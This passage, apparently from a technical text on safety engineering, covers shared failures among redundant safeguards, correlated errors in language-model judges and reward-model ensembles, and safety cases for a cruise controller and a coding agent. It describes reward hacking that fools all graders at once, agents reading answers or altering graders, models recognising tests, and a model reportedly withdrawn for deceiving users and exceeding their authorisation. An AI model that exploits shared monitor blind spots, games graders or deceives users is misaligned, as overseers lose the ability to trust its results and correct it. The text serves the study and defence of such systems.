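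An error rate per proposal can understate the risk when an agent can try again. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a check wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of approving at least one of ten unsafe actions and a 92% chance of approving at least one of 50. At He and Yu's rate, 100 different unsafe proposals would have a 26% chance of getting at least one approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious, since trying again after a rejection is normal behaviour. Wan and colleagues recommend determining the full set of permitted actions in advance, using a fixed calculation that the agent's proposals can't influence.

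A learned controller can have a proven backup where conventional software can already do part of the job. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations in which learned agents make proposals, validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms serve as the proven alternative, and a rules engine sits between them.

An engineer can create a backup action for the coding agent by making its changes reversible. The agent works on a copy, and a separate program keeps snapshots that the agent can't reach. The monitor can then determine exactly whether a command could alter a snapshot or affect anything outside the copy. If it couldn't, the last snapshot can still be restored, however bad the edit. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a password leak, so it is better not to give the agent the password at all. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that checks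 before execution are often safer for irreversible harms, and that filtering commands will not usually make an agent with broad access safe.

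## Redundancy and failures that safeguards share

A monitor or backup controller helps only if it works when the learned controller fails. The main weakness of this redundancy is *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail at once.

### Copies, votes and diverse designs

The simplest arrangement is *duplication*, in which two units do the same job and a comparator checks that they agree. A disagreement reveals a fault but not which unit has it, so the system needs a safe response that uses neither. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected itself after a disagreement, and the crew could land without it.

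*Two-out-of-three voting* lets a system keep running after a fault, because two good units outvote a bad one. If each unit fails independently with probability $p$, the vote fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million. The formula suits parts that wear out, because their failures are largely unrelated. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on a NASA-led experiment, warns against assuming the same of design faults.

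If three computers run the same cruise network, two can outvote the third when it has a memory fault. But if certain radar readings make the network accelerate towards a stopped car, all three computers give the same wrong command and voting doesn't catch it. The probability of that error is still $p$, however many copies there are. Hardware can have the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

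In *diverse design*, different people or methods produce each unit to avoid shared failures. For example, a hand-written rule or a second network trained on different data could check the original network.

### The car's fault tree, corrected

The earlier fault tree multiplied one unsafe command per 1,000 hours by a monitor that misses one in 1,000. Suppose instead that 5% of unsafe commands arise in conditions that also defeat the monitor, such as heavy spray. That path alone contributes

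$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.05 = \frac{5}{100{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

which is fifty times the 1 in a million that independence gave.

| Path (events per million hours) | Assuming independence | With shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One condition defeats network and monitor | 0 | 50 |
| Monitor misses for another reason | 1 | 0.95 |
| Radar fault | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 51 |

Making the monitor ten times more reliable in other conditions would only lower the total to about 50.

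To bring the shared path down to one per million hours, the engineer has to show that shared conditions account for at most 0.1% of unsafe commands. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 unsafe commands without such a miss. The network issues one per 1,000 hours, so collecting them on the road takes 3 million hours, the testing that the tree was supposed to avoid. A simulator can produce them faster, but only in conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that experiments cannot justify independence between separately written programs at very high reliability, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

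### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system chooses its output by vote among the versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

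Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they failed independently, the probability of two or more failing on the same input would be

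$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$. The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this predicts 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

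About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Separate work can produce shared failures because some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. The probability that two programs both fail on a random input is

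$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Multiplying two programs' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, one program in ten fails on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. On average, a program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 1,000,000, but here they fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

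### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected. They said that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had also used students and had much higher failure rates where they reported any. The programmers in their own experiment had tested their work before the acceptance tests. UCLA's longer specifications partly dictated the design, which reduced diversity. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults and never tested statistically whether failures coincided, even though different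 faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, ran that test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on independence, but neither side had data on whether a stricter process would reduce shared faults. Voting still helped, which Knight and Leveson never denied. A majority of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one program, an improvement of roughly 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the figure would have been about 1 in a million.

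Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

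Majority voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for over half of the original average, and any two good programs can outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, so voting gave almost no protection once two members shared the main mistake.

### Ensembles of reward models

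Using several reward models can also provide redundancy, since they may not all overrate the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to combine their scores, including the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An ensemble almost always did better than a single model. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of several responses, the lowest score and the penalised average prevented over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. The plain average failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning with PPO, preventing over-optimisation completely also required a small KL penalty.

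In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on the outputs of a model trained to score highly on one of them. Ensembles of reward models built from different language models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles built from a single language model.

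Even the better ensembles shared some errors, and training exploited them. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and an assistant overused formulaic answers. Training several models from scratch is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives, such as several small scoring layers on one shared model. These save money by sharing the part that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to vary.

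### How often language models make the same mistakes

Engineers increasingly use language models to check other language models, often from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or a basic design, and between more accurate models.

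Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two responses is better. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation this equals $n$. Otherwise it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges the engineer adds.

| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
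|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five smaller open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the top row come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker judges made the panel more diverse, but the top three's vote was more accurate on this test. The effective number therefore measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides and should not be used to pick the most accurate panel.

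Other fields show similar results. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven medical AI systems on difficult patient cases, most systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

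The measured correlation between models' failures depends partly on the answer key, because a mistake in the key makes every model that answers correctly appear to fail together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between models from six companies, which fell to 0.21 under a revised, provisional scoring.

### Why training finds the cases where all checks are wrong

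Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each grader's error into a part $c$ that all graders share and a part $u_j$ of its own. For $J$ graders whose individual errors are independent and equally variable,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

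Adding graders reduces only the part of the error that varies from grader to grader. Error that all the graders share doesn't show up as disagreement, and analyzing the scores alone can't reveal it, because a response that every grader overrates by one point gets the same scores as a response that really is one point better.

Searching for high scores makes the shared error worse. If an engineer keeps the best-scoring of $K$ attempts, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by up to $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. (This assumes errors without heavy tails and no constant bias.) With an invented standard deviation of 0.5 for the shared error and 1 for each individual error, the limits are:

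| Graders | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Reinforcement learning can do worse than this, because the agent learns from each success and moves towards the inputs on which the graders err. If hidden tests, a reviewing model and a transcript monitor must all approve the coding agent's work, training discourages hacks that fool only two of them, since these earn nothing, but reinforces hacks that fool all three. A reward ceiling does not help, because these hacks earn the same full reward as legitimate work.

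Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is a hack and a single check misses 1 hack in 10. If the odds of an undetected hack grow by half in each round of training, as in the earlier example, they reach even after about 17 rounds. With three checks that together miss 1 hack in 500, this takes about 27 rounds. The extra checks make undetected hacks 50 times rarer at the start but delay even odds by only about ten rounds.

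By then the three checks agree on almost every attempt, and an engineer could mistake that agreement for evidence that they are working. A check that plays no part in the reward gives a better signal. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with each other as training against one of them continued. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, because random error in a single measure cannot be distinguished from an error that all the graders share.

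### Looking for shared causes

An engineer can start by listing everything each safeguard depends on and marking whatever appears more than once.

| Shared item | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The network and a learned monitor both saw few sharp cut-ins in rain | Test both on separately collected data |
| Sensor | One radar supplies the network and the monitor | Freeze its reading and watch both |
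| Base model | The coding agent and its reviewer started as the same model | Compare with a reviewer of another origin |
| Grader | The reward model and the final judge learned from the same ratings | Have people score a random sample |
| Supplier | Two companies sell access to one underlying model | Ask about its origin and compare wrong answers |
| Specification | Every test omits the same case | Compare the tests with the hazard list |

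The names of models' suppliers are a poor guide to whether the models' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between the two had been publicly stated. Combining different types of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types and could not determine why.

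The list should therefore be accompanied by a measurement of joint failures. If two monitors miss $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ planted hacks and their failures are independent, the expected number of joint misses is $F_1F_2/T$. If each misses 40 of 1,000, that number is 1.6, so 12 joint misses would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The planted hacks should include unusual ones, because Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that programs written by 12 models failed together even more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones.

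Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to screen models before such a test. They measured the similarity of two models by how much better the models' answers compress together than separately, after correcting for how often each character occurs. Among 38 models, excess shared errors were about half as common in the least similar pairs as in the most similar. Similarity only weakly predicts shared errors for any particular pair, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a panel more reliable.

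### When a second safeguard is worth adding

The second monitor in the example catches 96% of all hacks but only 28 of the 40 that the first one misses, or 70%. The lower figure determines its value. If each missed hack costs $5,000 to put right, the second monitor saves $140,000 per 1,000 hacks. If it also raises 5,000 false alarms over the same period, at $20 each to review, it is worth adding only if it costs less than $40,000 to run. (All these figures are invented.)

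A second safeguard is a good investment if it meets these conditions:

- It catches a useful share of what the existing safeguard misses, as measured on those misses.
- It still does so after the agent has trained against it.
- Its false alarms, delays and extra parts do not create a comparable risk.
- The same money would not achieve more if spent on the existing safeguard.

Many panels of models fail the last condition. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent programs would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, compared with 98% for the best model alone.

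For the car, the corrected tree supports the opposite conclusion. Adding a lidar-based monitor that caught 80% of the unsafe commands in shared conditions would reduce the total from 51 to about 11 per million hours, while perfecting the existing monitor in all other conditions would barely change it.

The engineer should also keep the original safeguards as strong as before. Some supporters of N-version programming argued that voting would allow each program to be less reliable, and Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, making the programs about 18 times less reliable would have cancelled roughly the whole benefit of voting.

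## Arguing that the whole system is safe enough

A *safety case* combines the engineer's hazard list, proofs, monitors and test records into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it.

### The parts of a safety case

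For the cruise controller, the *claim* might be that the car never hits the car in front while operating within its limits. The *argument* for this is that a monitor always hands control to an emergency brake while there is still room to stop. The *evidence* consists of brake measurements and a proof of the switching rule. The proof holds only under certain *assumptions*, such as a dry road. A *rebuttal* is a reason the argument might fail, such as that rain can start at any time. The engineer has to answer each rebuttal or list it as a remaining risk.

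People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues cite a published framework that attaches test results directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results are enough.

Doubts about assumptions can matter more than the strength of the proof. Suppose a proof supports a rate of one collision per million hours if its assumptions hold, and the engineer is 99% sure that they do. If they don't, the rate could be one in 1,000 hours. The expected rate per million hours is then

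$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 \approx 11$$

In this invented example, about 91% of the total comes from the 1% doubt. A better proof would hardly change the total, but an afternoon spent measuring the brakes might change it noticeably.

### A case for the car

This case covers an improved version of the cruise controller. It has a verified network, a separate emergency brake that slows the car at 6 metres per second squared, and a monitor with its own lidar detector. It is limited to dry highways and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

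The engineer also has to assume how hard the car in front can brake. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, both cars at 30 metres per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the monitor must intervene at a gap of

$$d = \frac{30^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{8}\right) + 30 \times 0.1 \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

If the car in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead, the gap needs to be 28 metres, and with the original gap the cars collide at more than 8 metres per second.

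| Hazard | Mechanism | Evidence | What the evidence assumes | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap too short to stop | Monitor and emergency brake | Proof of the switching rule, brake tests | Dry road, working brakes, braking ahead of at most 8 | Harder braking ahead, worn tyres |
| Network speeds up or brakes late | Verification before release | Reachable-set proofs for every permitted starting speed and gap | The model matches the car, and the deployed network matches the verified one | Errors in the model, behaviour after the proof's time horizon |
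| Radar misses the car in front | Separate lidar detector | Frozen-radar tests, counts of joint misses | Few conditions blind both sensors | Heavy spray (most of the 11 events per million hours in the earlier example) |
| Car brakes hard with traffic close behind | Hard braking requires a detected obstacle | Counts of false interventions in simulation and on the road | Simulated traffic resembles real traffic | Rear-end collisions after a false detection |
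| Car leaves its operating limits | Rain and grip sensors, lower speed, warning to the driver | Tests on wet tracks | The sensors can tell wet roads from dry | The first seconds of a cloudburst, a slow driver |

The first two rows rest on theorems. Their assumptions are mostly about physical quantities, so the engineer can measure these and build in a margin. The other rows rest on counts and tests. The last row may be the weakest, because the first row's assumptions depend on it.

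### A case for the coding agent

The claim here is narrower, covering an agent that trains in a sandbox and then repairs a copy of a company's code, with a person approving each change. For illustration, the table includes some results from earlier sections as if the engineer had obtained them for this system.

| Hazard | Mechanism | Evidence | What the evidence assumes | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
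| Agent reads answers or alters the grader | Separate grading sandbox, no network | Attacks without hints succeed 12% of the time, down from 70% | The agent won't learn how the grader works | Attackers who can read the grader's code still succeed 63% of the time |
| Hack earns the ordinary reward | Fresh test inputs, penalty for recorded violations | Empty and constant answers score zero, honest ones pass | Written rules and logs cover the hack | Hacks that look like honest work |
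| Rare exploit earns an enormous score | Fixed reward ceiling | Replays of known exploits | Honest scores have a known range | Exploits that earn no more than honest work |
| Agent has learned to exploit flaws nobody has found | Tripwires kept out of training | No bait taken in 300 runs | The agent recognises at most four baits in five, and the baits resemble real flaws | A hack rate of up to about 5%, or higher if it recognises more |
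| Agent causes harm outside the sandbox | No credentials, external stop, snapshots out of its reach | Stop drills, replays of past incidents | Nobody has overlooked a connection | An unknown gap in the network |

This case is weaker, and more testing would not fix it. Most of the evidence is attacks that failed and baits the agent didn't take, so it is limited to what somebody thought to try. The case also depends on assumptions about what the agent knows and recognises. The engineer can't measure this directly, and training can make the assumptions false.

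The engineer can still use the agent for work whose results a person checks and can undo, but the same table would not justify giving the agent access to a live database.

Neither table can be more complete than the hazard analysis behind it, so Mylius suggests building safety cases on the results of STPA.

### What standards ask of learned parts

IEC 61508 gives each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures and guides the choice of development methods. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours. The invented fault tree for the car gave a rate of 51, or 11 with the lidar monitor, so neither version meets even SIL 1.

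SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 100 million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, contrasts such targets with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. A detector that is 99% accurate and examines ten images a second makes 360 mistakes an hour. Later images will correct most of them, but to reach SIL 4, the engineer would have to show that at most one mistake in 36 billion leads to a dangerous failure.

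The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, was still current in mid-November 2026. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. That reading is probably too broad, since *AI at work* (2021) says the table in question concerns AI used for error correction, which is not what a cruise network does. A more basic problem, raised in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), is that the standard's tables match methods to levels, but for AI it is hard to show that any method is effective enough for a given level.

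IEC (2026) lists November 13 as the close of voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition refers to three classes of AI technology from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III.

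The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes class I, and class II only if developers also meet a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. One part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The small cruise network might qualify as class II, but the coding agent looks more like class III. An engineer can avoid much of the difficulty by assigning the safety function to a conventional monitor, an approach the 2024 report also covers.

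Carmakers work with several more specific standards. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It requires developers to rate each hazard by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, and to write a safety case. Developers must work out for themselves how its rules for hand-written code apply to a trained network.

If a car brakes too weakly although nothing has broken, the hazard falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards from design limits and foreseeable misuse. Developers must search for the conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable, but they choose the criterion for acceptable risk themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. It requires safety requirements, control of the training data, an assurance argument and monitoring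 after release, but does not specify how accurate a network must be.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, centers on the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address and requires independent assessment and continued measurement once the product is in use, but it sets no pass mark for road performance.

DO-178C, the established aviation software standard, calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning instead proposes *learning assurance*, where developers justify the data, the training process and how well the model generalises within defined operating conditions. The guidance left reinforcement learning for later, so it would not yet have covered a controller trained like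 the one in the car.

None of these standards fits the coding agent well. IEC 61508, for instance, requires developers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis but leaves the countermeasures largely to security standards. Those standards mostly address intruders, but an agent that looks for flaws in its own grader is part of the system.

### OpenAI's safety cases

The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

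The guidelines apply only to training, but they cover many of the mechanisms in the coding agent's table. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include graders that penalise hacks, repeated test attacks on the sandbox, transcripts kept in write-once storage, and a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work stops.

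*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the approach to a model's whole life. OpenAI divides this into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to each next stage.

The first of those reviews may be the most important. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Safety then depends more on alignment, although the model may not have changed. The evidence for allowing staff use includes tests for evading restrictions and replays of recorded coding sessions, both of which are less reliable if the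 model recognises that it is being tested.

OpenAI's reviews can stop a release. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is encouraging, but a model that misleads its users is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it too. The reviews would face a harder test with a model that customers wanted but whose safety case was flawed.

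### When developers argue their own case

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they can easily collect support for a conclusion they already hold. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still marked "open".

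Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only justify a decision already made. They think AI developers risk producing such cases when they start the safety argument after training, when the main evidence is that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of its safety case. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to consider hazards from the beginning, when choosing training data and methods.

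Independent review is the most obvious remedy, and the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for assessors' independence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will spend four months testing claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion", which is the kind of claim a safety case needs. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and see safety-case documents.

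The reviewers' independence has limits. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The assessors may well find faults that OpenAI missed, but outsiders will be less able to judge what the assessors couldn't examine.

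A less demanding option is to record doubts about the system's safety. OpenAI's September guidelines include written dissents, a list of residual risks and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Some researchers also propose a *risk case*, in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a risk case would be useless alongside a safety case. Each written doubt also needs a deadline and someone responsible for resolving it, or it can stay "open" as the Nimrod's hazards did.

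Conditions for withdrawing approval work best when the team writes them before the system is approved, while nobody has a product to defend. For the coding agent, one condition could be that any confirmed use of a tripwire suspends the approval and only someone outside the development team can restore it.

### When to reopen an approval

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend putting the specifications that the safety case relies on under version control, along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. Four events should reopen the case.

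Retraining the cruise network invalidates its proofs, which a computer can repeat in hours or days, but the monitor's proof still holds. Nearly every row of the coding agent's table depends on the weights, so the engineer should approve one specific saved copy and repeat the attacks and baits before approving a new one.

A rainier region, new tyres or a new type of road can invalidate the assumptions behind the car's safety argument. A new tool or network connection can do the same for the agent. OpenAI's governance framework requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and a review at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

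If a tripwire fires once in 300 baited runs, the 95% upper limit on the hit rate is about 1.6%, only slightly higher than the 1% limit for no hits. The engineer should still suspend the approval, because the agent has shown that it will exploit a flaw, and the engineer cannot tell from the limit which other flaws it would exploit.

Suppose the car's safety case predicts one emergency intervention per 1,000 hours, and three occur in the first 500. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more would be about 1.4%. These near misses hurt nobody, but the case is probably wrong about the network or the roads. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates breaches of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm. Mowshowitz would also count attempts that a safeguard blocked or the model abandoned, since the next attempt may meet a weaker safeguard.
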